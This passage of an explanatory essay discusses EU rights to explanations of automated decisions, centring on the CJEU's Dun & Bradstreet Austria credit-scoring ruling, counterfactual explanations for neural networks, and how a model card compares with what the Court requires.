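Most medical devices are high-risk as products and aren't on that list, so a patient generally won't have this right when a network reads an X-ray. A patient could have it when a listed system ranks patients in an emergency department. The hospital might explain that the system scored the patient 40 out of 100, and that a nurse put other patients first because of this score and the patient's normal blood pressure. The patient could then dispute the blood pressure reading, which might be wrong. But this explanation doesn't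 cover why the system produced a 40, and Article 86 doesn't clearly require that. Courts may have to decide whether the "main elements" of a decision include the reasons for a score.

An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), goes further for decisions that a computer makes alone. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on what this means.

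### A refused phone contract

The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer, whom the Court calls CK. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had run an automated check and concluded that CK wasn't creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to disclose meaningful information about the logic of the check. The company went to court, arguing that trade secret protection meant it didn't have to tell CK any more than it already had.

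The company had told CK that it calculated a score by giving certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court found in 2019 that this didn't let CK understand the score. The score the company disclosed also suggested very good credit, although the operator had refused the contract because of a bad assessment.

When Vienna's authorities declined to enforce the 2019 decision, CK sued again. The new court appointed an expert, who concluded that the company should disclose at least these:

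- the personal data it had used about CK
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it had assigned to CK for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted CK to receive a list of other scores produced by the same rule over about a year, to check that the company was telling the truth. The Austrian court then asked the CJEU what the GDPR required.

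### What the Court required

The CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand so that people can give their view and contest the decision. They must be able to tell which of their personal data the company used. A company can't avoid the duty by pointing out that its calculations are complex.

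A formula isn't enough by itself. Suppose a score is 0.3 times a value for age plus 0.7 times a value for address, and the company looks up both values in long tables. An applicant who received only the formula might not know whether their address had helped or hurt their application. The Court also rejected a detailed account of every step as too long and hard to follow.

A general statement is also inadequate, because it gives too little information. "We gave your data equal weighting" is short and clear, but CK couldn't use it to work out why a score that looked good had ended in a refusal. If that score differed from the assessment the operator actually used, the Court said, the company had to explain how it had reached that assessment.

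As a middle course, the Court suggested that the Austrian court could find it sufficient if the company told CK how far a change in the personal data would have changed the result. For example, the company might write, "With the same income and two more years at your current address, you would have been accepted."

A company could do this for a neural network by rerunning it with altered inputs, without examining its weights. The results would be true statements about how the network behaves, which a saliency map can't guarantee, but they could still mislead. Suppose a network refuses everyone who is under 25 or lives in a certain district, and a 24-year-old from that district applies. The network would still refuse the applicant if only their age or only their address were changed. A company that varied one item at a time would therefore conclude that neither mattered, although they were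 the only reasons for the refusal. With 20 items of data, the company would have to try 190 pairs as well as the 20 single changes to rule this out, and some effects might appear only when three items are changed together.

The ruling therefore leaves open whether companies must explain faithfully how a neural network reached its result. A strict reading of "actually applied" would require this, but nobody can yet give a full account for a large network. Since complexity is no excuse, companies might under that reading have to use readable models for such decisions, as Rudin recommends. The Court's suggestion points to a more lenient reading, under which rerunning the network with a few well-chosen changes to the input would be enough. The lenient reading seems more likely to prevail, because companies can produce such an explanation and people can use it to contest a decision.

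### A model card as an answer to CK

Suppose the company had instead sent CK a complete model card for a credit-scoring network, with all nine of the original sections filled in:

| What the Court requires | What the card would offer |
|---|---|
| Which of the person's data the company used | At best, the kinds of data the network takes |
| How the company used them to reach this result | The type of model and how the developer trained it |
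| A concise and intelligible form | A page or two, with terms such as "false positive rate" |
| Enough to contest the decision | Error rates for groups of people |

The card would not be an adequate explanation, even if every entry were accurate. Its developer wrote it before CK applied, so it can't contain CK's data or the reasons for CK's result. If the card reported that the network wrongly refuses 15% of reliable payers under 30, a young applicant who was refused would have reason to suspect a mistake but wouldn't know whether their own refusal was one.

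The company could still give a better answer by combining the card's list of inputs with CK's own data and two or three reruns showing what would have changed the result. A lawyer could use the card's error rates to argue that the company should have had a person review the case. But each applicant needs a separate explanation, even though a single card can serve everyone considering buying the model.

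The CJEU was also stricter about secrecy than "Model Cards for Model Reporting", which lets developers withhold details of proprietary training data. Under the ruling, a company that claims a trade secret must show the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person should receive. The CJEU held that Austria couldn't keep a rule that normally refused access whenever a trade secret was at stake. Requiring companies to show the information to an authority or court also partly solves the problem of trust, because an official can compare the short explanation with the actual formula even if the applicant never sees the formula.

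The ruling will rarely help patients, because it covers decisions based solely on automated processing. It generally doesn't apply when a doctor considers a model's score and then makes the decision. The patient would then have to rely on the doctor for an explanation, and the doctor may know no more about the score than what is in the model card.
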